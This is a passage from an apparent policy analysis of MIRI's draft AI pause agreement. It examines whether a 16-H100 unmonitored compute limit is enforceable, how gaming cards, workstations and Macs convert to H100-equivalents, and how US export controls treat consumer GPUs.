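For the listed cluster sizes from 1,000 chips down, the authorities would register each cluster at about the time it could complete a forbidden run. Searching for the largest clusters first is sensible because they are the most urgent and the easiest to see. The timing is much worse for clusters of 16 to 100 chips. A cluster of 50 H100s would need less than eight months to reach 10^24 FLOP, but the authorities might not find it until the second year. The estimates also conflict with the agreement's 120-day deadline for governments to locate all covered clusters and move them into declared facilities.

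Satellites and electricity records can reveal large data centres, but not 16 H100s. An H100 uses about 700 watts, similar to the average American home, so 16 of them use about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car. For clusters of this size, Scher and colleagues rate mandatory reporting, payments to owners who hand in their chips, sting operations and surveillance of the black market as the most useful tools for national authorities. They expect sales records, inspections, interviews and whistleblowers to help, but not reliably.

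Much of this depends on owners being honest, and many chips have already left the legal market. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would be enough for more than 6,000 clusters of 16.

MIRI says that a cluster of 16 H100s "unfortunately probably isn't reliably monitorable". A higher limit would be easier to enforce, but MIRI chose 16 because it thought this was about as low as governments could go. The notes to the treaty on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website had already explained the limit there partly by saying that lower thresholds are increasingly infeasible.

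Both texts still allow the limit to be lowered to eight H100-equivalents, and the technical body would assess the limit and change it if needed. A limit of eight would allow one standard eight-chip server. It would double the time needed for 10^24 FLOP to four years, and post-training up to 10^23 FLOP would take almost five months. Inspectors would also have to find every cluster of 9 to 16 chips, in a search that the authors already expect to be unreliable. Honest owners would comply but many dishonest ones would not, so the lower limit would add less safety than it would with full compliance.

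### Whether sixteen is too strict

One reader of the agreement objected online that the limit was too low. At 16-bit precision and 50 percent utilisation, 16 H100s would need 1,981 years to match the largest known training run, of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, far longer than the pause is likely to last. Since runs of that size had not caused a catastrophe, the reader saw no reason to forbid clusters that could not match them within a human lifetime. Such a small cluster would also lack the memory for a frontier run.

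The reader suggested a limit at which an unmonitored cluster would take about 50 years to train a model as good as those at the frontier. To be cautious, the reader assumed that methods would become ten times as efficient, which reduces the necessary computing to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Fifty years is about 1.58 × 10^9 seconds, so the number of chips is

5 × 10^25 ÷ (1.58 × 10^9 × 0.5 × 10^15) ≈ 63,

or 64 H100s as a round number.

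One of the agreement's authors replied that the two sides had started from different compute limits. The agreement bans runs above 10^24 FLOP, so an allowance has to be small enough to make runs of that size impractical, rather than runs of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The author also recommended using the 8-bit speed, which is twice as high. The table shows how this affects the three candidate limits, assuming 50 percent utilisation and no improvement in methods.

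| Unmonitored H100s | Time to reach 10^23 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 146 days | 4 years | 2,000 years |
| 16 | 73 days | 2 years | 1,000 years |
| 64 | 18 days | 6 months | 250 years |

Whether 64 H100s are too many depends on whether 10^24 FLOP is the right ceiling. If it is, they are too many, because a group could complete a forbidden run in six months, an ordinary length for a training project. But MIRI set the ceiling far below the frontier as a precaution, and it also says that the main goal is to let the world have the most advanced AI it can without substantially increasing catastrophic risk. Someone who thinks the ceiling is too cautious can fairly say the same about the hardware limit derived from it.

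The reader's method gives a better test, because it does not rely on the 10^24 limit. Using the 8-bit speed cuts the answer from 64 H100s to 32. If methods become 20 times as efficient instead of ten times, it falls further, to 16. Scher and colleagues cite a historical rate of a threefold gain each year, at which a twentyfold improvement takes less than three years. MIRI reported that more recent data suggested a much faster trend. It also expected one or two years to pass before an agreement came into force, so most of the tenfold improvement that the reader allowed for across 50 years could have happened before the pause began.

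Sixteen is a reasonable limit even for someone who thinks the frontier models of 2025 are safe and wants only to keep small groups from matching them for 50 years. However, the calculation is very sensitive to further progress, and another twentyfold improvement would lower the limit to less than one H100. An allowance of 64 would be defensible if a research ban stopped nearly all progress from the first day, or if a dangerous model needed far more computing than Grok 4. If the dangerous level were ten times higher, the same formula would permit ten times as many chips. MIRI hopes that the dangerous level is above the best existing models, but does not know by how much.

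The differences between the proposed limits are small compared with these unknowns. If the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, lowering the limit from 16 chips to eight would delay that ability by less than eight months, and lowering it from 64 to 16 would delay it by about 15 months. A drafter who expects the research ban to fail would gain little from any of the three limits.

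## What gaming PCs, workstations and Macs count for under the sixteen-H100 limit

Scher and colleagues state their limit in H100s, but manufacturers rate consumer machines in several other ways. Whether an owner is near the limit therefore depends on which specification an inspector converts. For the fastest gaming card, the limit is 38, 41 or 76 cards, depending on the specification.

### Converting the fastest gaming card

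The RTX 5090, the top model in Nvidia's current gaming range, is worth less than half an H100. A buyer could wrongly conclude that it is worth more than three, because Nvidia's product page, *GeForce RTX 5090*, advertises 3,352 "AI TOPS" (trillions of operations per second), while an H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

The advertised figure is for 4-bit arithmetic, and it includes the doubling that some chips achieve by skipping zeros, which the draft agreement excludes. In its technical description of the chip, Nvidia also lists the speeds without this doubling: 1,676 trillion operations per second at 4 bits, 838 trillion at 8 bits and 419 trillion at 16 bits. All three give the same Total Processing Performance:

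419 × 16 = 838 × 8 = 1,676 × 4 = 6,704

An RTX 5090 counts as 0.42 of an H100, which has a TPP of 15,824. The sixteen-H100 limit is 253,184 TPP, or 37.8 RTX 5090s, so an owner could keep up to 37 without monitoring.

This conversion overstates the gaming card's value for training. When a chip multiplies large tables of numbers, it adds many products to a running total. During training, developers normally keep that total in 32 bits, even if the numbers being multiplied have only 16, because rounding errors would otherwise build up. With 32-bit totals, the RTX 5090 runs at half speed, or 209.5 trillion operations per second. The H100 does not slow down, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives its speed as about 990 trillion in BF16, a 16-bit format that developers use with 32-bit totals. By this measure, the gaming card is worth 0.21 of an H100, and it takes 76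 cards to exceed the limit.

The RTX 5090's slowdown with 32-bit totals seems to be a commercial choice, because Nvidia sells the same chip without the slowdown in a workstation card, the RTX PRO 6000. The workstation card has 11 percent more processing cores and a 9 percent faster clock, which account for its 20 percent lead over the RTX 5090 in 16-bit arithmetic with 16-bit totals. Nvidia lists the workstation card at 503.8 trillion operations per second with either 16-bit or 32-bit totals, and with 32-bit totals that is 2.4 times the gaming card's speed. An inspector who used the lower figure for gaming cards would be relying on a restriction that Nvidia could drop from its next model.

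The agreement's wording supports the higher figure. Its TPP formula refers only to the bit length of the numbers being multiplied, and it calculates a cluster's capacity from "the sum of per-chip TPP". The text as written therefore gives 38 cards, although 76 is a better guide to what the cards could do in an ordinary training run. With 8-bit numbers, 32-bit totals and 50 percent utilisation, 37 RTX 5090s would need about four years to perform 10^24 operations, twice as long as 16 H100s. They would probably take much longer in gaming PCs joined by ordinary network cables.

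A change in training methods could reverse this. The RTX 5090 runs 4-bit operations at full speed even when it adds up the results in 32 bits. The H100 has no 4-bit mode and is fastest at 8 bits, with about 1,980 trillion operations per second. If developers learned to train entirely in 4 bits, 19 gaming cards would perform as many operations per second as 16 H100s. The 4-bit operations would be less precise, so the same number of them would not necessarily produce an equally good model.

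### Consoles, laptops and workstations

The next table applies the same method to other machines. The speeds exclude the gain from skipping zeros. Manufacturers do not publish H100-equivalents, so the last column shows each machine's TPP divided by the H100's.

| Machine | 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | TPP | Memory (GB) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, for comparison | 989 | 15,824 | 80 | 1 |
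| RTX 5090 gaming card | 419, or 210 with 32-bit totals | 6,704 | 32 | 0.42 |
| RTX 5080 gaming card | 225, or 113 with 32-bit totals | 3,602 | 16 | 0.23 |
| RTX 5070 gaming card | 124, or 62 with 32-bit totals | 1,976 | 12 | 0.12 |
| Laptop with RTX 5090 Laptop chip | 225, or 113 with 32-bit totals | 3,600 | 24 | 0.23 |
| Xbox Series X console | 24 | 389 | 16, shared | 0.02 |
| RTX PRO 6000 workstation card | 504 | 8,061 | 96 | 0.51 |
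| DGX Station desk-side system | 2,500 | 40,000 or 60,000 | 252, or 748 in total | 2.5 or 3.8 |
| Mac Studio with M5 Ultra | about 120 | about 1,900 | 512, shared | about 0.12 |

Nvidia advertises the RTX 5070, the mid-range card, at 988 AI TOPS, which converts the same way as the RTX 5090's figure. The console's speed is twice the 12 trillion 32-bit operations per second that Microsoft quotes, because its graphics chip handles 16-bit numbers twice as fast. Scher and colleagues were right that a few old consoles would not matter, since exceeding the limit would take about 650 of these consoles.

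The laptop chip's name is misleading, because HMC-Tech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture GPUs List* gives it 10,496 processing cores, fewer than half as many as the desktop RTX 5090. Its speed also depends on how much power the laptop gives it, so an inspector could not work out its H100 equivalent from the model name alone. The 150-watt version can perform 1.8 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second with zeros skipped. The 95-watt version can perform 1.4 quadrillion, which would lower its score from 0.23 to 0.18 of an H100.

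Nvidia's DGX Station is a desk-side computer for AI developers that contains a current data-centre chip. Asus, Dell, HP and other manufacturers sell it, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). The table gives two TPP figures for it because its chip is unusually fast in 4-bit arithmetic. Nvidia lists 15 quadrillion operations per second at 4 bits without skipping zeros, which gives a TPP of 60,000. At 16 bits the chip performs 2.5 quadrillion, for a TPP of 40,000. The draft agreement does not specify which format to use when the results differ. An owner could keep four DGX Stations without monitoring by the 4-bit figure, or six by the 16-bit figure.

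Either way, a single DGX Station is faster than an H100, so governments would be expected to monitor its sale. Three RTX 5090s bought together would also exceed one H100 by TPP (1.27 H100s), but not by speed with 32-bit totals (0.64).

### When memory decides the answer

The next table shows how many machines it takes to exceed 16 H100s by each measure, including the agreement's 1,280-gigabyte memory condition:

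| Machine | By TPP | By 16-bit speed with 32-bit totals | By memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 38 | 76 | 41 |
| RTX 5080 | 71 | 141 | 81 |
| RTX 5070 | 129 | 257 | 107 |
| RTX 5090 Laptop | about 70 | about 140 | 54 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 32 | 32 | 14 |
| DGX Station | 5 or 7 | 7 | 6, or 2 with all its memory |
| Mac Studio, 512 GB | about 130 | about 130 | 3 |

An owner is covered once their hardware reaches either the TPP threshold or the memory threshold. Desktop RTX 5090s and 5080s reach the TPP threshold first, but the RTX PRO 6000 workstation card reaches the memory threshold first. Fourteen RTX PRO 6000s would therefore be subject to inspection, even though together they are only as fast as seven H100s.

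The Mac Studio is the extreme case, a small desktop computer whose main processor and graphics chip share one pool of memory, so the graphics chip can use far more memory than a gaming card has. In August 2026, Apple (2026) announced a version with the M5 Ultra chip and up to 512 gigabytes of memory, and said the largest configuration would arrive in late October. The previous model had also offered 512 gigabytes, but Apple withdrew that option in March because of a memory chip shortage, according to MacRumors (2026).

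Apple does not publish the M5 Ultra's speed in FLOP/s. It says only that the chip's peak speed for AI is up to 4.3 times that of the previous M3 Ultra. The 120 trillion in the tables is an estimate based on a tester's measurement of related graphics cores in an Apple phone chip. Each core performed about 1.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and the M5 Ultra has up to 80 cores. The true figure could easily be a third higher or lower, but that would not change the result.

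If shared memory counts as accelerator memory, three of these Macs have 1,536 gigabytes in total and exceed the limit. Their combined speed is about 0.36 of an H100's, roughly 2 percent of what the agreement allows. At 50 percent utilisation, they would need about 21 months to perform the 10^22 operations at which a training run requires approval, and 175 years to perform the 10^24 at which it is banned.

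People are likely to own such clusters. Apple promotes groups of four Mac Studios, joined by cables that carry up to 120 gigabits per second, for running the largest models whose weights are public. Such a group would have 2,048 gigabytes of memory and half the speed of one H100. Nvidia invites customers to link two DGX Stations, which together have more than 1.4 terabytes of memory, counting both the main processors' and the graphics chips'. These machines are best at running existing models, which the agreement permits.

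Counting shared memory would also weaken the argument that few individuals can afford to exceed the limit, because that argument is based on the $500,000 price of 16 H100s. A Mac Studio with 256 gigabytes costs $11,219, according to U-M Tech Shop's *Mac Studio, 2026, Apple M5 Ultra, 4TB SSD, 256GB RAM, 80-Core GPU*. Five of them have exactly 1,280 gigabytes and would be exempt, but buying a sixth would bring the total price to about $67,000 and subject the owner to inspection.

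Three Macs would add almost no speed to the illicit distributed training that the memory condition is meant to prevent. The condition would no longer cover them if it applied only to clusters that also had a minimum speed, such as that of two or four H100s. Negotiators could also exclude shared memory, but manufacturers might then have a reason to design powerful AI machines that use it. The earlier treaty on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website has no memory condition, so it would not restrict any of these Macs.

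### What gamers own

Most gaming PCs are far slower than one with an RTX 5090. The best regular evidence comes from Valve, which runs the game store Steam and surveys its users' hardware every month. In November 2026 the most common graphics card was the RTX 5070, in 3.68 percent of the PCs surveyed, according to TechPowerUp's *Steam Hardware Survey*. HardverFokusz.hu's *Az RTX 5070 lett a legnépszerűbb videókártya* (2026) reported that cards with 8 gigabytes of memory made up 35 percent of the total and those with 12 gigabytes made up 21 percent. Only 2.3 percent had 24 gigabytes.

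These shares are not very reliable. In July the survey put 16-gigabyte cards at 25.9 percent, ahead of every other size, but by November their share had fallen to 17 percent. Gamers do not replace their cards that quickly. HotHardware suspected a quirk in how Steam examines the PCs, because the most popular individual models in July had 8 or 12 gigabytes. The survey also covers individual PCs, so it cannot show how many people or businesses own dozens of them.

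Even so, households almost certainly fall under the limit. A family with four RTX 5070s has the equivalent of half an H100 by TPP, and would need another 125 cards to exceed the limit. MIRI's estimate that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PCs also seems to overstate the speed of consumer hardware somewhat. The range fits the RTX 5080, since an H100 is 4.4 or 8.8 times as fast, depending on the measure. But an H100 is 8 or 16 times as fast as an RTX 5070, and many of the PCs in the survey have older or cheaper cards.

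### An internet café with forty gaming PCs

Businesses can reach the limit more easily. An internet café or esports venue with 40 PCs, each with an RTX 5090, would count as 17 H100s by TPP. Because the GPUs are in the same place, the agreement's wording would make the venue a covered chip cluster. Its graphics memory would total exactly 1,280 gigabytes, which would not exceed the limit. With RTX 5070s instead, the venue would count as five H100s, so the rule would affect expensive or very large venues but not typical ones.

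The government would have to ensure that a business of this kind kept its PCs in a declared facility open to inspectors, who would continuously check what the chips were doing. It would also have to update a register at least every 90 days, listing the type and number of the cards, how they were connected, and their serial numbers where available. Moving a card elsewhere would require 14 days' notice and the approval of the agreement's technical body. A broken card would count as a working one until officials had certified its destruction.

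The owner also could not avoid the limit by selling three cards, because the agreement bans splitting up existing clusters. Its solution for small clusters is to move the chips to a larger data centre and use them remotely. That would leave the café with little reason to exist, since its customers could stream games at home from a data centre.

Scher and colleagues plainly did not intend this, since they write that the limit should be high enough "to prevent regular people from breaking the rules". Others have read them the same way. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), a study of how to detect AI training from measurements of a chip's activity, cites them for the claim that governance proposals generally do not cover consumer hardware. The study still included the RTX 5080, the RTX 5090 and a gaming laptop among its nine GPU models, to test whether its method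 works on different hardware.

However, the authors' commentary supports the stricter reading. It says the agreement relies on total computing capacity instead of separating AI chips from other chips, and that a set of chips above the limit needs monitoring if its owner could configure it to train or run AI models. Anyone can do that with an RTX 5090. An official who wanted to leave the café unmonitored would have to put the authors' stated aims ahead of the definition's wording.

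The annex that is supposed to define AI chips could settle the matter. Scher and colleagues note in the commentary that inspectors could recognise today's AI chips by their large amount of high-bandwidth memory, an expensive type stacked beside the processor, and by their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. Gaming cards have the circuits but use a cheaper type of memory, so the café would be exempt if the annex required both features.

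An exemption based on memory type would also cover any number of RTX PRO 6000s, workstation cards that also use the cheaper memory. A hundred of them have the speed of 51 H100s, and at 8-bit precision and 50 percent utilisation they could perform 10^24 operations in about eight months. The exemption would therefore need a second rule for workstation cards. An exemption for venues that use their PCs only for games would be narrower, but someone would have to check what the PCs were used for after closing time.

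### A dispute over the right comparison

In 2025, participants in an online forum argued about whether MIRI had understated the effect on consumers. The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book had claimed that AI chips were typically tens to thousands of times better at AI work than standard computers, by which it meant consumer CPUs, the general-purpose main processors in computers. One critic said the comparison made no sense, because owners of gaming GPUs would be the first consumers to run into the prohibition. The critic also doubted that an H100 was thousands of times better than a consumer GPU.

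A MIRI author who helped write the passage accepted that the prohibition would begin with GPUs. The author wrote that the H100 was not 1,000 times better than the best consumer GPUs, and probably not even ten times better. But the author defended the comparison with ordinary computers as a way to judge how burdensome the treaty would be. In the author's view, banning the fastest consumer GPUs would be tolerable, while banning consumer laptops would be extremely burdensome or impossible. The author guessed that an H100 was between three and 300 times better than most laptops at AI tasks, but knew of no good published comparison.

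The critic then pointed out that most of a laptop's computing power is in its graphics processor too, so its CPU speed is a poor guide to how the treaty would affect laptop owners. The author agreed. MIRI had already added a footnote explaining where the original claim came from.

The H100 and the RTX 5080 are roughly equal in speed at ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, for which Nvidia lists the RTX 5080 at 56 trillion operations per second. Most AI work runs at lower precision on the chips' matrix circuits, where the H100 is four to nine times as fast. Another participant had claimed that both chips ran at about 50 trillion operations per second and differed mainly in memory, but later partly withdrew the claim because of this difference.

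Nvidia's specifications support both the critic and the author's revised estimate. An H100 is 2.4 times as fast as an RTX 5090 by TPP, and 4.7 times as fast when both add up results in 32-bit precision. The original comparison with CPUs was accurate enough for an office PC but understated how close gaming PCs were to regulated hardware.

The author's reply also went further than the agreement's commentary on what governments might control, and expected a treaty to classify Nvidia's desktop GPUs for AI work as AI chips. These GPUs are often within a factor of three of Nvidia's data-centre chips. The RTX PRO 6000 fits that description, at half an H100, but so does the RTX 5090 by TPP. The author held these views only weakly and preferred to leave the definition to the technical body.

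Restricting the fastest gaming cards without restricting any laptops would be hard. The RTX 5090 Laptop chip is as fast as a desktop RTX 5080 and has 50 percent more memory. A restriction that started at the RTX 5080's speed would therefore cover some laptops. Both chips would remain unrestricted if the threshold were set just below the desktop RTX 5090.

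## US export controls: a law that already separates gaming cards from data-centre chips

US export law already has a threshold very close to that level. Since November 2023, special rules have applied to sales to China of chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, about 0.3 of an H100. The desktop RTX 5080 and the RTX 5090 Laptop chip are below that line, and the desktop RTX 5090 is above it. The rules are also more lenient towards chips that their makers do not sell for data centres. They show how manufacturers and officials behave once a law separates gaming cards from AI chips, although nobody wrote them with a pause in mind.

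### The October 2023 test

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, first restricted AI chips in October 2022 to slow China's military use of AI. The original rule covered chips that exceeded both a limit on processing performance and a limit on the speed of connections to other chips, according to *Where the Chips Fall*, a history of the controls by the think tank CSIS. Chip designers could therefore disable some of the connections and keep selling to China. Gaming cards were outside the rule because they never had such fast connections.

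A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the condition about connections. The new test uses a chip's TPP and its performance density, which is the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The density test covers smaller chips that are modest individually but could match a large one if a buyer combined several. For sales to China, the rule worked as follows:

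| Performance of the chip | Designed or marketed for data centres | Not designed or marketed for data centres |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | Licence needed, normally refused | Exporter notifies the bureau and may ship if it does not object |
| TPP of 1,600 to 4,800, density of 5.92 or more | Licence needed, normally refused | Exempt |
| TPP of 2,400 to 4,800, density of 1.6 to 5.92 | Notification | Exempt |
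| TPP of 1,600 to 2,400, density of 3.2 to 5.92 | Notification | Exempt |

The notification procedure takes 25 days, during which several agencies review the sale. The exporter needs a written purchase order and cannot use the procedure to sell to military buyers.

The RTX 5080's chip has an area of about 378 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 9.5. It is exempt as a gaming card, but if Nvidia sold the same chip for data centres, it would need the same kind of licence as an H100.

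The Bureau of Industry and Security said it added the exemption so that the wider controls would "not increasingly control certain non-datacenter ICs" (integrated circuits, or chips). The exemption stops at 4,800 and has no schedule for raising that figure, so it covers gaming cards only until they reach it. The bureau also asked the public how to define more precisely which chips are "not designed or marketed" for data centres.

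The rules specify how to rate a chip whose TPP differs by bit length, a question the MIRI draft leaves open. The highest TPP counts, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Officials use the highest speed that the manufacturer advertises, excluding the gain from skipping zeros. Under a sixteen-H100 limit, this method would let an owner keep four DGX Stations, not six.

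### Gaming cards made for the Chinese market

The RTX 4090, Nvidia's fastest gaming card in October 2023, scores about 5,280, which is 10% above the threshold. In a filing on the day the government announced the rule, Nvidia (2023) listed both the 4090 and the H100 among the products that would need a licence.

Six days later, the government told Nvidia that the licence requirement applied immediately to chips above 4,800 that were "designed or marketed for datacenters". Tom's Hardware's *US Govt Speeds Up Export Restrictions for Nvidia's GPUs* quotes Nvidia's list of affected products, which includes the L40S but not the RTX 4090 gaming card. The L40S is a data-centre card that uses the same chip design as the RTX 4090 and is about 10% faster. Nvidia had to stop shipping the L40S to China at once, while the restrictions on the RTX 4090 took effect on 17 November.

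Nvidia designed a slower card, the RTX 4090 D, instead of notifying the bureau of its RTX 4090 sales and waiting for an answer. The new card has about 11 percent fewer active processing cores, which takes its TPP just below 4,800, and PC Gamer's *US Gov sanctions won't impact Nvidia's RTX 4090D shipping to China* confirmed that Nvidia could sell it in China. Nvidia did the same with the next generation. The scores below are converted from advertised speeds in the same way as the RTX 5090's.

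| Card | On sale | TPP | Compared with 4,800 | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | October 2022 | about 5,280 | 10% above | 24 | 1,008 |
| RTX 4090 D | January 2024 | about 4,700 | 2% below | 24 | 1,008 |
| RTX 5090 | January 2025 | 6,704 | 40% above | 32 | 1,792 |
| RTX 5090 D | January 2025 | 4,750 | 1% below | 32 | 1,792 |
| RTX 5090 D V2 | August 2025 | 4,750 | 1% below | 24 | 1,344 |

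The RTX 5090 D, the version for China, is 29 percent slower than the full RTX 5090 at AI but just as fast at ordinary 32-bit graphics arithmetic and ray tracing, according to the specifications in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090D V2 limits AI performance even more*. Nvidia charged $2,299 for it, $300 more than for the full card, so the rule left gamers in China paying more for the same graphics performance on paper.

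A TPP below 4,800 did not keep the card exempt for long. In 2025 the US government restricted the H20, a data-centre chip that Nvidia had made for China, and seems to have extended the restriction to the RTX 5090 D, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia planning new RTX 5090 'DD' variant for China*. The replacement had the same AI speed but a quarter less memory and memory bandwidth, which suggests officials had begun to object to the card's memory as well as its speed.

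In May 2026 China's customs authority told card makers and logistics companies that it would not approve imports of the replacement, the RTX 5090 D V2, according to Peddie's *Second best not good enough, says China*, which relayed a report by the trade site HKEPC. The authority gave no reason. Peddie considers the card unsuitable for serious AI work, but that is hard to reconcile with China's decision to leave the RTX 5080 on sale, since the banned card is about 32 percent faster at AI work and has 50 percent more memory.

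All three reduced cards are within about 2 percent of the limit. A treaty drafter should likewise assume that the fastest unrestricted product will be as fast as the law permits. Each of these cards counts as 0.30 of an H100, so 54 of them would exceed MIRI's sixteen-H100 limit. The export rules have no such limit on the total, and they apply the same performance test to each chip however many someone buys.

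### Whether gaming cards can replace data-centre chips

*Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, examines whether the lenient treatment of gaming cards undermines the controls. It simulates Chinese buyers stockpiling as many high-end cards as they can until 2035. In the baseline scenario, they import cards legally and avoid provoking stricter rules. The second scenario, which IAPS considers implausible and uses as an upper bound, assumes massive investment and broad access to the market. In the third, better enforcement reduces legal imports and pushes some of the trade to smugglers. IAPS reviewed the technical literature and interviewed experts in distributed computing to estimate how well the cards would work.

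One estimate is that a well-funded buyer could assemble hundreds of thousands of cards, or even millions, within ten years. Better policy and enforcement could cut that number to about a third.

IAPS found that Chinese users were probably already running small and medium-sized AI workloads on gaming cards. Workshops in China were replacing the memory chips with larger ones, or rebuilding the cards to fit into servers. Large training runs are harder because the cards are the wrong shape for standard racks, the driver software causes problems, and Nvidia's licence terms forbid data-centre use, which limits support and warranty. IAPS thinks a substantial engineering effort could overcome all of these obstacles.

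The remaining disadvantage would be speed. The study estimates that data-centre chips would train large models about three times as fast as gaming cards in 2025 and about five times as fast in 2035, mainly because gaming cards have lower peak speed and memory bandwidth. Surprisingly, it does not list slow connections between cards as a main cause, even though Nvidia's recent gaming cards have no direct link for exchanging results during training. A group without the engineering budget that IAPS assumes would probably be slowed by more than a factor of three.

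A high-end gaming card ran at a third of the speed of a data-centre chip but cost less than a tenth as much, so it did more than three times as much training per dollar spent on chips.

By these estimates, the stockpile could quickly reproduce GPT-4 and, within five years, train a model as large as IAPS then expected GPT-5 to be. The first claim is plausible, since even at 25 percent utilisation, 100,000 RTX 5090s using 8-bit arithmetic with 32-bit accumulation would perform the 2 × 10^25 operations needed to train GPT-4 in about three weeks. IAPS was not very concerned, because the stockpile would not keep China level with the frontier and would probably provide a fifth or less of the computing power of China's own AI chips.

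Neither reason would reassure someone enforcing the MIRI agreement. Its ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4, and about 150 RTX 5090s could reach that in a year under favourable conditions. IAPS thinks demand for gaming cards depends largely on whether Chinese developers have domestic chips to use instead. Under a pause, inspectors would monitor data-centre chips in every country, so anyone who wanted to train a forbidden model would have a much stronger reason to use gaming cards.

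The study's main recommendation was to keep the distinction between data-centre chips and other chips for the time being and eventually replace it with a technical one. IAPS knew of no technical definition that chip designers could not get around. It also recommended that the bureau:

- monitor how many gaming cards go to China and what buyers use them for;
- refuse the notification procedure to companies on US restriction lists, and for any future gaming card that is highly suitable for large AI workloads;
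- require exporters to check their customers properly.

It proposed that Nvidia and its competitors void the warranties on gaming cards used in data centres, withdraw support for them, and make their gaming and data-centre products easier to tell apart.

### The rules in late 2026

The government has since relaxed the controls on some data-centre chips and tightened others. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, officials decide case by case whether to allow exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Previously they would normally have refused such exports. The new TPP ceiling is more than four times the 4,800 at which the licence requirement begins, and was set high enough to include Nvidia's H200, a version of the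 H100 with more memory.

In return, exporters must meet several conditions. The customer must have procedures for screening its own users, so that a military body cannot rent the chips remotely. The exporter must list any intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment to confirm the chips' processing performance, memory bandwidth, connection speed and memory capacity. Total exports of a product to China, measured by TPP, may not exceed half of what the manufacturer has shipped to customers in the United States.

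The January rule has no separate provision for gaming cards, and it did not amend the exemption or the notification procedure. An RTX 5090 is far below both ceilings, and IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* interprets the policy as open to every chip below them. On that reading, a company could apply to export the card under the new policy. The conditions would be awkward to meet, because they were written for data centres with physical security and a list of users. The policy also covers only exports from the United States, but companies assemble many gaming cards in Asia.

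The January rule requires laboratory tests only for licence applications, so it misses the cards for which they would be most useful. According to Peddie, Nvidia limits the AI speed of the RTX 5090 D V2 through firmware, the software built into the card. Whether the card's score is really below 4,800 therefore depends on how well the firmware works. But because its advertised score is below 4,800, the card does not need a licence under the performance test.

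The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it is meant to stop customers avoiding the controls by renting chips in other countries (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Data centres abroad now need a licence if they use controlled chips to provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule also extends the licence requirement for advanced computing items to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Gaming cards with a total processing performance above 4,800 are in the same control category as data-centre chips, so the extension could affect sales of the RTX 5090 in those countries unless an exception applies.

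The November rule also gives factories fewer ways to show that a chip is not for data centres when its designer is not on the government's approved or authorised lists. Since 2025, when a factory exports an advanced chip that it made for another company, the law has presumed that the chip is for data centres and belongs in the strictest category. The factory could rebut this with a datasheet from a trusted designer, or by showing that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the 2025 text raised that limit to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029, which allowed for rising transistor counts in ordinary chips. The November change should have little effect on Nvidia's gaming business, but an unknown company can no longer rely so easily on calling its product a consumer chip.

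### Using the export test in a treaty

The annex missing from MIRI's agreement could define AI chips as the export rules do. The three Mac Studios that exceed the agreement's memory limit would then be exempt, because their TPP is low and Apple does not sell them for data centres. An internet café with any number of RTX 5080s would also be exempt, but one with 40 RTX 5090s would still need inspectors.

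The same definition would exempt 1,000 RTX 5080s in a warehouse, which together are as fast as 228 H100s. At 50 percent utilisation, which would be hard to reach with gaming cards, they could perform 10^24 operations in less than four months. A treaty could use the export test to decide which individual products are harmless, but it would still need to limit the total that one owner or site may hold.

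The marketing label has a similar weakness. It describes what the manufacturer intended, which an official can check against advertisements, licence terms and the shape of the card, but not what the owner does with the card after the sale. If a workshop rebuilds a gaming card for a server rack, the card keeps its original classification.

A fixed TPP line also catches products that regulators did not have in mind. *A Growing Yard*, from Georgetown University's CSET, found that CPUs were beginning to cross the export thresholds because designers had added circuits for AI arithmetic. Three Tachyum CPUs appeared to need a full licence for China, and 13 of Intel's Xeon data-centre processors appeared to need at least a notification. CSET thinks the bureau probably did not intend to control CPUs. A successor to the RTX 5080 gaming card would also cross the line if it were a third faster.

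The bureau has been able to revise its rules almost every year because it needs no other government's consent. An international agreement would probably take longer to revise, and its drafters would have to decide in advance what happens when an ordinary product reaches the limit.

Export controls are also easier to enforce than a limit on holdings. They apply when a chip crosses a border or changes hands abroad, and a few large companies with a great deal to lose make most of the sales. They do not restrict what people own at home, so an American can buy any number of RTX 5090s or H100s without violating them. The controls therefore provide no evidence about whether officials could find existing clusters or whether the public would accept a search for them.

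The rules on remote access come closer to what a treaty would require. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes such restrictions as a shift from blocking individual shipments to managing how much computing power customers accumulate and how they use it. But the rules apply to data centres and their foreign clients, not to a person with a room full of gaming PCs.

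## AI 2040's Plan A: counting the world's consumer devices together

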